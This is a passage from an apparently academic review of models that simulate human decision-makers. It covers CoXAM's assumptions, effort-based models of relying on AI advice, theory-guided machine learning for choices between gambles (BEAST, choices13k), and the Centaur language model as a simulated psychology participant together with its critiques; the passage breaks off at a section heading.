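The controller's training also introduces assumptions. A person facing the wine task already has some idea of how well mental arithmetic or a quick guess tends to work. To give simulated users similar experience, Bin Rawshan and colleagues first trained the controller on four other datasets. They acknowledge that the selection is limited and that the controller may have learned expectations specific to it. If those datasets favoured trees, simulated users would begin with a preference for trees that real people might not share. Retraining the controller on different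 sets of four datasets would show how much the results depend on this choice.

Simulated users and volunteers may also have received different feedback. The controller's inputs include how often each strategy has succeeded so far. The volunteers could learn this in the forward task, where they saw the AI's answers, but not in the counterfactual task, where nobody told them whether an edit had worked. If the counterfactual controller received the same input, simulated users had information that people lacked. People who never learn that repeating an old edit usually fails have little reason to stop, however much they value their time.

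### Whose behaviour the model describes

The study included 340 people, and another 300 (47% of everyone who took part) failed the comprehension screening. The screening questions covered basic points, such as whether the explanation always matches the AI and whether to read a tree from the top or the bottom. Screening makes sense in an experiment about how people reason with explanations they understand. But CoXAM has no strategy for someone who reads a tree from the bottom, and a designer's actual users may include many people who would have failed the screening.

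CoXAM also has no forward strategy for people who ignore the explanation. Its simulated users in the rules condition always trace the tree, apart from a 5% chance of a random click on each trial. In the CoAX study, roughly a quarter to a third of people with importance bars appeared to ignore them. If some volunteers in the rules condition also ignored the tree, fitting CoXAM to their answers would make them look forgetful or noisy. A designer might then try to make the tree more memorable when the problem was that people were not using it.

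The instructions may also have influenced the strategies. The tutorial for weights suggested the shortcut of focusing on attributes that usually have large partial sums and checking whether their values are very high or low, which is close to intuitive weighting. The undergraduates had described something similar, but people in the online study may have used it partly because the tutorial suggested it. Users without that tutorial might do more arithmetic or give up sooner.

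Bin Rawshan and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on CoXAM. They recommend using it to form hypotheses, which designers should then test on real users, and say that the strategies should come from interviews with people who resemble the intended audience. They point out that a designer who optimises explanations only for the two simulation tasks could neglect trust, satisfaction and other goals. They would add language models to CoXAM to give the controller prior knowledge, but not to replace it.

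### Effort in decisions about AI advice

Evidence from another kind of task supports including effort in a user model. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, studied people who could either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. They assume that a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

p_A ≥ p_H − m/(r + l)

where p_A and p_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, m is the cost of the person's effort, r is the reward for a right answer and l is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and thinking feels like a cost of 1 penny. Someone who would be right 70% of the time should then accept advice from an AI that is right only 54% of the time. This would look like excessive trust, but the person may know exactly how accurate the AI is.

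Holstein and colleagues tested this by changing the payments. Their 180 participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6 pence for any right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for solving the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving it themselves when the AI was unsure. The first group accepted the AI's answer without trying the image on 50.5% of trials, the second on 13.0% and the third on 19.9%. The third group did so on 10.1% of trials when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it was not.

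A user model like Li and Yin's would have predicted no change, because payment is not one of its inputs. An effort model correctly predicts the direction of the change but would not have predicted everything people did. Many in the second group chose to solve an image but then gave the AI's answer to collect the bonus, so they relied on the AI more than the 13.0% suggests.

Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but by the usual formula, effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation would not be significant with 60 people per group. The drop in acceptance is large enough to be convincing on any reasonable test. The researchers also note that effort and unaided accuracy are hard to observe and vary from person to person. The same difficulty arises in CoXAM when estimating how much each extra second counts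 against a strategy.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) tries to infer such limits from behaviour. Its simulated users look at an object in one part of a maze and have to remember it to choose the right exit. Each user has a fixed chance of forgetting at every step and plans as well as possible given that limit. Users with a 40% chance of forgetting learn to look at the object for longer, those with a 70% chance go back to check it, and those with no memory guess without looking. An observer that knows the maze and the form of the memory model can closely estimate a user's forgetting rate within 100 steps. CoXAM still needs this kind of recovery test, although this one was easy because the observer interpreted the behaviour with the same model that generated it.

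Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, apply a similar idea to people who accept or reject an AI's suggested edits. Larger edits take more effort to check, so the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(G − w·g(d))))

where G is how much the edit would improve the work in the user's eyes, d is the size of the edit, g(d) is the burden of checking it, w is how much that burden matters to the user, and k is how consistently they respond. In one of their examples, G = d, g(d) = d², w = 0.5 and k = 1, so the user is equally likely to accept or reject an edit of size 2. By calculation, the response reveals most about w when the edit has a size of about 3, which the user would accept only 18% of the time.

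The same principle could improve a study like CoXAM's. To estimate how much a volunteer values time, researchers should show cases where the quickest strategy and the most accurate one give different answers. The wine task includes some of these cases, but in the mushroom task the tree is both quickest and most accurate, so choosing it reveals little about how much the person values time. Zhu and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users, where it helped when checking was hard but not when it was easier.

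People may also stop consulting an AI altogether. *When not to help* (2025) models when an AI should offer advice. It allows for people who ignore the advice but assumes the advice is always right. Mayer (2026), in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, studied real people who could switch an AI's advice off and on while making decisions. Advice that seemed irrelevant could lead them to switch it off, and they were slow to switch it back on even when it would clearly have helped. Mayer built a cognitive model of these choices into a planner that decides when to offer advice. CoXAM would need a similar option to simulate a volunteer who gives up on a decision tree after a few bad trials and does not look at it again when it would be useful.

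## Choices between gambles: how much data a learner needs to match a theory

The learners compared with CoAX had only ten practice cases, which favoured a model with built-in knowledge. Research on choices between gambles shows what happens to that advantage when learners get hundreds or thousands of cases.

A typical problem offers a choice between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. The gamble pays more on average (0.8 × $4 = $3.20), but many people take the sure $3. Expected utility theory can explain this by assuming that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If people value a sum by its square root, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to them and the sure $3 is worth 1.73. Prospect theory adds that people distort probabilities. Someone who treats 80% as 70% values the gamble at only 0.7 × $4 = $2.80, even if every dollar counts equally.

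Choices between gambles suit the comparison because a few numbers describe each problem completely, so researchers can generate thousands of new ones. There are also well-developed theories of these choices to test. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* recounts that researchers had studied such choices for more than 70 years, mostly with variants of prospect theory, before an open prediction competition in 2015 brought in other assumptions.

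The theory to beat in that competition was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). It adds up the difference in expected value, the results of a few imagined draws from each option, and some random noise. The imagined draws reflect four tendencies. In the example, three of them favour the sure 3: assuming the worst (3 against 0), treating all outcomes as equally likely (3 against 2), and seeking the best chance of a gain (100% against 80%). The fourth, avoiding regret, favours the gamble because it turns out better 80% of the time.

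Most of these studies predict the share of people who choose each option and score the prediction by its mean squared error. The errors below are multiplied by 100, so a score of 1 means predictions typically miss by 10 percentage points, and a score of 4 means they miss by 20.

### Theory as training data

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) first trained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's answers to about 100,000 generated problems, then made small adjustments to it using real human choices. For the 2015 competition they had only 450 data points from 90 problems, and for a second competition in 2018 they had 1,050 from 210 problems.

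| Method | Error, 2015 competition | Error, 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on human choices only | 7.39 | not reported |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then human choices | 0.53 | 0.48 |

With so little data, the network without BEAST was typically off by 27 percentage points, and the network with it by 7. The 2018 result was a 31% improvement on BEAST and a 16% improvement on the winner, though the paper gives 16% as the improvement on the theory. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the winners, who had to predict choices that nobody had published yet. Bourgin and colleagues also searched about 20,000 network settings to find those that worked best across their datasets.

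They then collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems from workers on Mechanical Turk. Training on increasing shares of it shows how the value of the theory declines:

| Problems used for training | Error without BEAST | Error with BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| About 400 | 2.0 | 1.38 |
| About 10,400 | 0.947 | 0.945 |

With 400 problems, the network that started from BEAST was slightly better than a random forest trained on all the data (1.41). Starting from BEAST made almost no difference with 10,400 problems.

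BEAST's error on choices13k is about 2.5, according to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024). A network with no theory therefore became more accurate than BEAST after training on somewhere between 100 and 400 problems. It would have needed more if BEAST's settings, which came from laboratory data, had been adjusted to the online workers.

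Some of the remaining error of 0.9 is noise that no model could predict, because each problem had about 16 participants, who chose five times in a block. If the true split is 50–50, the observed share will typically be off by 6 to 12 points by chance alone, depending on how often people repeat their own choices.

### Loosening a theory step by step

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) removed the theories' assumptions one at a time to find which ones limited predictive accuracy. They used 9,831 problems, training on about 9,000 and testing on the rest.

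The researchers began with expected utility theory but let a network learn the value of money instead of choosing a formula for it. With about a quarter of the data (some 2,400 problems), the learned curve beat every formula that earlier theorists had proposed. Next they let a network learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory, and this version beat the published ones with about a fifth of the data. A less constrained model could assign any value to a gamble, as long as that value didn't depend on the other gamble. The least constrained model was an ordinary network that took both gambles as input together.

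Removing that last restriction helped most. Learned expected utility predicted the majority's choice on 81.4% of problems, learned prospect theory on 82.3% and the unrestricted network on 84.8%. People apparently judge a gamble partly by comparing it with the alternative. BEAST, which also allows for this, predicted choices best when data were scarce, but the unrestricted network did better as the amount of data grew.

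The ranking of some theories also depended on the amount of data. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, did better than the original on small datasets but worse on large ones, so decades of small experiments could have favoured the wrong version.

Peterson and colleagues then added some theory back to their model. Their "mixture of theories" has two curves for the value of money and two for probability, and a network sets the blend for each problem. When one gamble is better in every respect, the model predicts a fixed share of mistakes. It predicted as well as the unrestricted network (84.2% of majority choices) and needed less data, because it only had to learn when to use each curve.

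### Theory as an input

Researchers can also give a theory's prediction to a learner as an extra input. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports how this worked in the 2018 competition, which had 210 training problems and 60 test problems. Twenty teams submitted models. The winner, from Bourgin's team, gave BEAST's prediction to boosted decision trees, along with features based on BEAST's separate tendencies.

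With a dataset of this size, the only submission that learned without any behavioural theory came 16th. A purely behavioural model based on BEAST came second, with predictions not significantly worse than the winner's. To make the scores easier to interpret, Plonsky and colleagues calculated how many people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than each model did. This was about 24 people for the winner, 23 for the behavioural model and 15 for the model without theory.

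Not every theory was equally useful. On problems without feedback or hidden probabilities, Plonsky and colleagues compared theories alone and as inputs to a random forest, with 182 problems for training and 48 for testing:

| Theory | Error alone | Error as an input |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, with random choice | 1.98 | 1.90 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, without random choice | 14.06 | 2.32 |
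| Priority heuristic (compares one feature at a time) | 23.78 | 3.75 |

The learner corrected much of the error caused by a poor theory, but a good theory alone still did better than a poor theory combined with a learner.

The published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to two large datasets. Boosted trees combined with BEAST predicted choices more accurately than networks trained on extensive data, even where BEAST alone did badly. The combination also predicted choices in unfamiliar experimental settings better than using people's choices in another setting as the prediction. So although a plain network can overtake BEAST after training on a few hundred problems, BEAST still adds useful information for a learner trained on thousands.

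### When a network meets a different dataset

All the learning curves above come from training and testing on the same kind of data. Thomas and colleagues instead trained models on either the 2015 laboratory data or choices13k and tested each model on both. Every network in this table except the fourth was first trained on BEAST's predictions.

| Model | Error on laboratory data | Error on choices13k |
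|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network tuned on laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same network with added noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Network trained on choices13k only | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |

The network trained on more than 10,000 online problems predicted the laboratory choices about half as well as BEAST. However, BEAST had an advantage because its settings were fitted to laboratory data. When tested on the online workers, it did as badly as the network trained on laboratory data, so its built-in theory did not keep it accurate when people chose with a different level of care.

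Thomas and colleagues traced the gap mainly to problems with an obviously better option. The share of people choosing that option was nearly always between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, but ranged from 62% to 97% online. To test whether the online workers were simply choosing more randomly, they moved the laboratory network's predictions toward 50% and then assumed that 27.6% of the workers were guessing. A prediction that 90% of people will choose an option becomes 80% after the first adjustment and 72% after the second.

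This closed more than half of the gap with only two extra numbers. But Thomas and colleagues estimated both numbers from choices13k, so the explanation is after the fact. The numbers also don't show why people were noisier. The online workers earned 75 cents plus a small bonus, while the students in the laboratory could win much more, and the two groups may also have differed in how well they understood the task.

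Apparent noise may also be a pattern that the model cannot represent. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) compared seven neural networks with the standard model of the Horizon Task, in which people choose between familiar and less familiar options. All seven fitted the choices better than the standard model, and the best had an NLL of 0.43 per choice, against the standard model's 0.54. Some behaviour that the standard model treated as random was therefore predictable.

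### New people or new problems

A change of dataset usually brings both new people and new problems. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They used data from 44 groups of people who had stated the guaranteed amount they valued as much as a given gamble. Each group gave about 2,750 answers on average.

When trained and tested on the same group, a random forest and another flexible method beat expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 cases, but only slightly. Prospect theory's error averaged 6% higher than the forest's. Andrews and colleagues then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, dividing its error by the lowest error that any model achieved when fitted directly to the second group. The forest often transferred well, but its failures were much worse than prospect theory's. The middle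 90% of its ratios ran from 1.02 to 6.42, compared with 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory.

When the researchers looked only at groups that had answered the same questions, the methods transferred almost equally well. The forest's large failures came from unfamiliar gambles, for which it had no similar examples. A theory can still calculate an answer for these gambles because its formula applies to any payoff and probability.

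Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, tested transfer with a model of twelve simple rules, each of which picks an option or abstains. In the opening example, the rule that compares the worst outcomes picks the sure 3, while the rule that compares the most likely outcomes picks the gamble. The model learns how much weight to give each rule on different kinds of problem, and an option's predicted share is the total weight of the rules that pick it. Seror trained this model and versions of Peterson and colleagues' models on choices13k, then tested them without adjustment on 180 problems from the 2018 competition.

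| Model | Error on choices13k | Error on competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expected utility | 2.22 | 3.18 |
| Learned prospect theory | 2.06 | 3.25 |
| Unrestricted network | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| Mixture of theories | 1.14 | 9.43 |
| Twelve rules | 1.17 | 1.48 |

The rules did better than the mixture of theories until training used about 70% of the data, and they transferred best. On individual choices, the transferred mixture did worse than a coin flip (an NLL of 0.75 compared with 0.69). Seror attributes the mixture's poor transfer to its flexibility, since it could also fit choices that had been shuffled at random among the problems. But flexibility cannot be the whole reason, because the unrestricted network transferred well. A failure this severe needs its own explanation before anyone counts it against theory-based models in general.

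Seror also reports that the rules close 97% of the gap between learned expected utility and the best benchmark, the mixture of theories. But boosted trees in the same paper had a lower error than the mixture, 0.96, and the rules close about 83% of the gap between learned expected utility and the trees. More than half of the rules' total weight went to two rules that represent inattention, one that always picks the left option and one that always picks the right. Seror warns that these two may partly absorb errors that the other rules cannot explain.

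Automated searches can also produce compact theories. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a search over formulas that rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory from choices13k data. The version of prospect theory it found predicted the majority's choice on 82.4% of problems, about the same as learned prospect theory. The best-performing formula was somewhat more complex. It values each gamble much as prospect theory does, but bases the choice on each gamble's advantage over the other.

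### Choosing how to combine theory and data

A model needs less data if it has a correct assumption built in, but a false assumption limits how accurate it can become. For example, learned expected utility cannot represent a person who judges one gamble by comparing it with the other, so more data stop improving its predictions after a certain point. An unrestricted network can learn such comparisons, but only from examples of them.

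When a theory supplies training data, as in Bourgin and colleagues' work, further training on human choices can gradually override what the network learned from the theory. The finished network runs without the theory, but its predictions are hard to explain. When the theory's prediction is an input, the learner can keep using it however much data it sees. The 2018 winner's predictions correlated at 0.96 with BEAST's, so BEAST's explanation of a choice usually applies to them too. This method works only if someone can run the theory on every new case.

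Using theory as a constraint, as in the mixture of theories or the twelve rules, keeps the model readable but rules out behaviour that its designers did not allow for. In *BEAST-Net*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky applied this approach to BEAST itself. They rewrote its logic as a function that a computer can adjust smoothly, and let a neural network set its parameters from data.

### What applies to users of explanations

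The thresholds from gambling studies do not apply directly to explanations. Everything relevant to a gamble is usually on the screen, and feedback mostly illustrates probabilities that people have already read. A volunteer predicting an AI's label for a wine has to learn what the AI does, so the prediction depends on which practice wines came before and which ones the volunteer remembers. A learner would need examples of many practice histories as well as many wines.

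However, the number of choices is not necessarily an obstacle. A plain network overtook BEAST with 400 problems, or roughly 8,000 judgments, about a third as many as the CoAX volunteers made.

Predicting how people will respond to a new explanation format is harder, and closer to the problem of unfamiliar gambles in the study by Andrews and colleagues. A cognitive model has an advantage there only if its formula still applies. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) shows how this condition can fail. It tests BEAST as a source of both training data and features for gambles described in words, such as a steady option with no chance of a large reward. Models without behavioural theory did better on these descriptions. BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities, and CoAX would have the same difficulty with an explanation written in sentences, because sentences have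 no bar lengths to add up.

Predicting individuals is also harder than predicting averages. When Peterson and colleagues tuned the mixture of theories to individual participants, its error was 5.8, only 8% lower than prospect theory's 6.3. In Seror's tests on group averages, the mixture's error was 45% lower than that of learned prospect theory. With few choices per person, added structure may not help. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tested a structured two-stage model on 10 to 100 examples per decision-maker. The model learned faster than standard methods when the decision-makers were simulated, but with real participants it was only about as accurate as logistic regression.

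BEAST had proved accurate in an open competition before anyone used it to train networks, but CoAX has not yet been used to predict held-out volunteers. Plonsky and colleagues' method offers an easy way to test whether CoAX improves prediction. Researchers could train one learner on the screen and the practice history, train another that also receives CoAX's predicted probability, and compare their NLL on new volunteers. If the second learner did no better, CoAX would be adding nothing to prediction beyond what the data already provided, although its strategies might still help to explain people's mistakes.

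## Centaur and other language models as simulated participants

A language model can read almost anything that a volunteer can read, so it could simulate a person reading an explanation written in sentences, which neither CoAX nor BEAST can do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model that uses this ability to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur applies imitation learning on a much larger scale than Li and Yin's network, with 10.7 million recorded choices instead of 4,080 and 160 experiments instead of four tasks.

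### How an experiment becomes text

The training data, Psych-101, cover 60,092 people. The researchers wrote out each person's whole session as one text, with the instructions first and then everything the person saw, chose and learned on each trial. Double angle brackets mark the choices. In one transcript that Binz and colleagues print, the person is offered the gamble that opened the previous section and presses the key for the sure 3. Other transcripts involve slot machines, remembering letters, and predicting the weather from tarot cards. An average session has about 178 choices and 4,200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

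A wine session would fit this format. One line might list the wine's five values and five bar lengths, the label the volunteer clicked, and the AI's answer. But the model would receive the bar lengths as exact numbers, as CoAX does, so it could not represent someone who has trouble reading the bars.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), the researchers say they chose only experiments with public data on every trial and a task they could put into words without losing much. They acknowledge that this excludes experiments that can't be described well in words, that most participants came from Western, educated and rich societies, and that the transcripts leave out information about individuals, such as age and personality.

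### Training on the choices alone

Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. Binz and colleagues left its 70 billion weights unchanged and added small adjustable parts, called low-rank adapters, to its layers. A layer that used to compute XW now computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, W holds the original weights, α is a scaling factor, and L₁ and L₂ are thin tables of numbers that training adjusts. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it contains 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000 at the width the researchers used. The adapters added roughly 100 million parameters, increasing the model's size by 0.15%.

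The training loss was the negative log-likelihood of the human choices alone, so the model was not trained to predict other text, such as instructions or outcomes. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting.

Centaur predicts a choice by processing the person's real session up to that point and assigning each option a probability. This is partly like machine theory of mind, because its weights encode general patterns in how people behave and the transcript shows how this person has behaved so far. Unlike ToMnet, which adds up its summaries of past episodes, Centaur processes the record in order, so its predictions could in principle reflect that someone has stopped trusting an explanation.

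### Tests on new people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. They compared it with Llama without the extra training and with 14 specialised cognitive and statistical models, including prospect theory and several models of learning from rewards. The table gives the average NLL per choice.

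| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

An NLL of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the option a new person chose, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison.

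The cover-story test used a task in which people make two choices in a row to reach a reward. In the training data, they flew spaceships to planets in search of treasure, and in the test they rode magic carpets. The third-option test used a three-option game called Maggie's farm, which extends a two-option task from the training data. Psych-101 includes no games of this kind with exactly three options, though it has some with more.

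The specialised models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone in the training data. The models could still learn from a person's wins and losses, but they could not adjust to someone who learned unusually slowly or chose unusually randomly. Centaur could pick up such traits from the transcript. For the new experiments, the specialised models kept the parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. This explains why one of them scored 0.98 on Maggie's farm, not far below the 1.10 expected from random guessing among three options. A version fitted to a few people playing Maggie's farm might have done much better.

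The logical reasoning result is hard to interpret. The questions were based on the entrance test for American law schools, which offers five answers per question. If the experiment did too, random guessing would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Llama's score of 1.92 would then mean that it often assigned high probability to answers people did not give, and the extra training may mainly have made the model's predictions less confident.

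Binz and colleagues also related Centaur's predictions to nearly four million response times. Centaur does not output times, so they used its uncertainty, on the principle that people take longer when a choice is less predictable. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models and 75% for Llama. These percentages include variation explained by differences between groups in the data, such as slow and fast responders, so they overstate what Centaur's uncertainty explains by itself. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur and found that its reaction times and short-term memory were considerably different from people's.

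### Predicting people from their habits

People often repeat their last choice or alternate between options, whatever the task, so a model can use these habits to predict choices without taking the task into account. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested Centaur with either the task or the history of choices removed. In some experiments, Centaur still beat the specialised models when it had only the history. In others, it did worse than those models without the history.

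Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. When Liu and Ding deleted only the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It beat them on two when its input contained only the sequence of keys that people pressed.

Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur did not switch to J and still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand instructions.

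That conclusion is too strong for this test. The transcript still showed a person pressing both keys and winning or losing points. A reader who fully understood the new instruction would see within a few trials that this person was ignoring it, and would expect them to continue. Centaur also did significantly worse with every altered version than with the original text, so it was using the wording to some extent. A fairer test would give the altered instruction to real people, or have Centaur generate its own choices from the first trial. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers give it absurd instructions.

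The results with the task removed are a bigger problem for a designer. Suppose Centaur predicts wine volunteers' clicks mainly from their previous clicks. It could score well on recorded sessions with signed bars and just as well on sessions with importance bars, because the real clicks already reflect the effect of each format. But it might not be able to predict that effect before anyone has clicked.

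The tests on new people and new experiments do not rule this out, because habits such as repeating the last choice carry over from one person to another and from a task about spaceships to one about magic carpets. Ding told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that a test can miss this kind of shortcut if the training and test data both contain it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that hidden regularities in Psych-101 may contribute to Centaur's success.

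### Generating a whole session

When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input includes that person's real choices so far, so its earlier errors don't carry forward. A designer with a new explanation has no such record, so the model has to generate the whole session, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. Binz and colleagues call simulating a whole session this way a much stronger test.

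*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a task in which people choose between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through, the odds swap without warning. People usually change machines several trials later. A program that predicts each choice by repeating the person's last one will be right on almost every trial except the one where the person switches. If the same program plays by itself, it repeats its own last choice, so it doesn't change machines after the odds swap.

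For example, suppose someone changes machines on 10% of trials, mostly after losses. A program that gives a 90% chance of repeating the last choice has an average NLL of 0.33, far better than the 0.69 of a coin flip. When the program plays by itself, it changes machines about as often as the person, but at random moments, and it spends half its time on the worse machine.

In principle, a model that predicted every next choice perfectly would also generate realistic sessions, because the probability of a whole session is the product of the probabilities of its choices. But average NLL barely rises when a model fails on a rare and important trial. If the model gives the crucial switch a probability of 1% when it should give 50%, its average NLL over 100 trials rises by only 0.04. Centaur's average lead over the specialised models is about three times as large, so it could mispredict every such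 switch this badly and still have a lower average NLL than they do.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on predicting choices and on playing by itself. On the slot machines, it predicted choices better than Llama 3.1 70B, but when playing by itself it reacted less to the swap than Llama, which adapted more realistically. In some of its 32 simulated sessions, Centaur never changed machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random.

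The sessions they predicted in this test came from a simple learning model and not from people. After each outcome r (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), the learning model updates the value V of the machine it chose:

V ← V + 0.5(r − V)

A machine with a value of 0.94 therefore drops to 0.23 after two losses, which makes a switch likely. The test shows that Centaur can predict people's choices well and still behave differently from them when it makes its own, but it doesn't measure exactly how large the difference is.

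The other two tests used human data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and must notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this task. By itself, it stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones substantially more often than people did, and a specialised model was better at both predicting and generating choices.

The results for the third task, the Horizon Task, conflict with those of Binz and colleagues. In this task, people explore a less familiar option more when they have more choices left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this effect by itself, and that its choices did not improve over the session as people's did. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned similar rewards, averaging 54.1 points compared with people's 52.8. They supported the claim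 about rewards with an equivalence test, which Nguyen and Gonzalez's gridworld study lacked. However, the test was lenient because it allowed a difference of up to 3 points, which is about the standard deviation among people (2.9).

Simulated participants can also match people's average reward without matching the pattern within a session. That could explain why the two findings about performance differ, but not why the two about exploration do. Running both analyses on the same simulated sessions would show whether the disagreement comes from the simulations or from the measures.

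Binz and colleagues' best evidence that Centaur generates realistic behaviour is that its simulated participants vary as people do. In the spaceship task, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and some do a mixture of both. Centaur's simulated sessions included all three types. In another experiment, people predicted the moves of players in simple games. Centaur predicted human players' moves 64% of the time but those of an artificial player with similar statistics only 35% of the time, and people were also better at predicting the human players. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means Centaur has picked up on things that matter in human cognition.

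These simulations are the original paper's main answer to the critics. When Live Science published its article, Binz and colleagues had not replied to its questions about Liu and Ding's results. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and had not refuted the wider programme, but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

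### Using Centaur to find a missing strategy

Even a model that relies on shortcuts can help researchers improve a cognitive model. Binz and colleagues show this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether four experts, some more reliable than others, liked each one.

The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to describe how people chose. Its suggested strategy was to pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties using the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this strategy into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the NLL plus 2 for each fitted parameter. It scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur's 72.5.

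They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend:

score = σ × (ratings weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

If only the best expert likes product A and only the two worst like product B, A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ. So people with σ above about 0.62 will tend to choose A. The blend had an AIC of 71.7, as good as Centaur's.

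This result also qualifies Centaur's lead over specialised models. When the researchers fitted the two-parameter formula to each person separately, it matched a model with 70 billion parameters. However, the formula had an advantage because AIC scores it on the same choices used to fit it.

CoAX's designers could use the same method to look for strategies their interviews missed, such as counting the bars. They would first need to check that Centaur was not predicting those choices only from the volunteer's previous clicks.

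*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a more automated version. Agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro designed experiments and developed theories, while Centaur supplied 25 simulated participants for each experiment. The study then tested the theories on ten human experiments that the agents had not used, and concluded that theories developed from simulated data can generalise to people. Errors in Centaur's behaviour matter less here because the theories are finally tested on human data.

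### Larger datasets and newer models

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. It covers more children and cultures than Psych-101. It also records details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, so researchers can check whether a model's responses vary as real people's do.

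Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The finding in the paper's title is a warning for research on explanations, because the simulated participants in that research are usually assistants. Developers train assistants to give good answers, but a simulated participant has to give the answers people give, including wrong ones.

Other researchers are trying to avoid relying on a very large model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trains smaller models on Psych-101, and notes that nobody has tested whether they can predict results more extreme than any in that dataset. It also repeats a warning that cheap simulated data could lead researchers to favour questions these models can handle. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) uses Psych-201 to argue for a compact cognitive model. Binz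 and colleagues' smaller version of Centaur, built on Llama 3.1 8B, predicted familiar experiments well but was less reliable on new ones.

Reading an AI explanation is more like studying a document than playing slot machines. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) moves toward this kind of task by applying foundation models of human cognition to how people understand computer code. Ye and colleagues' Chiron model also covers published studies in management and applied psychology, with 15 whole studies held out for testing. Records from these studies combine statistics about people with archived model responses, so they are a less direct test than individual human choices.

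### Language models in place of readers of explanations

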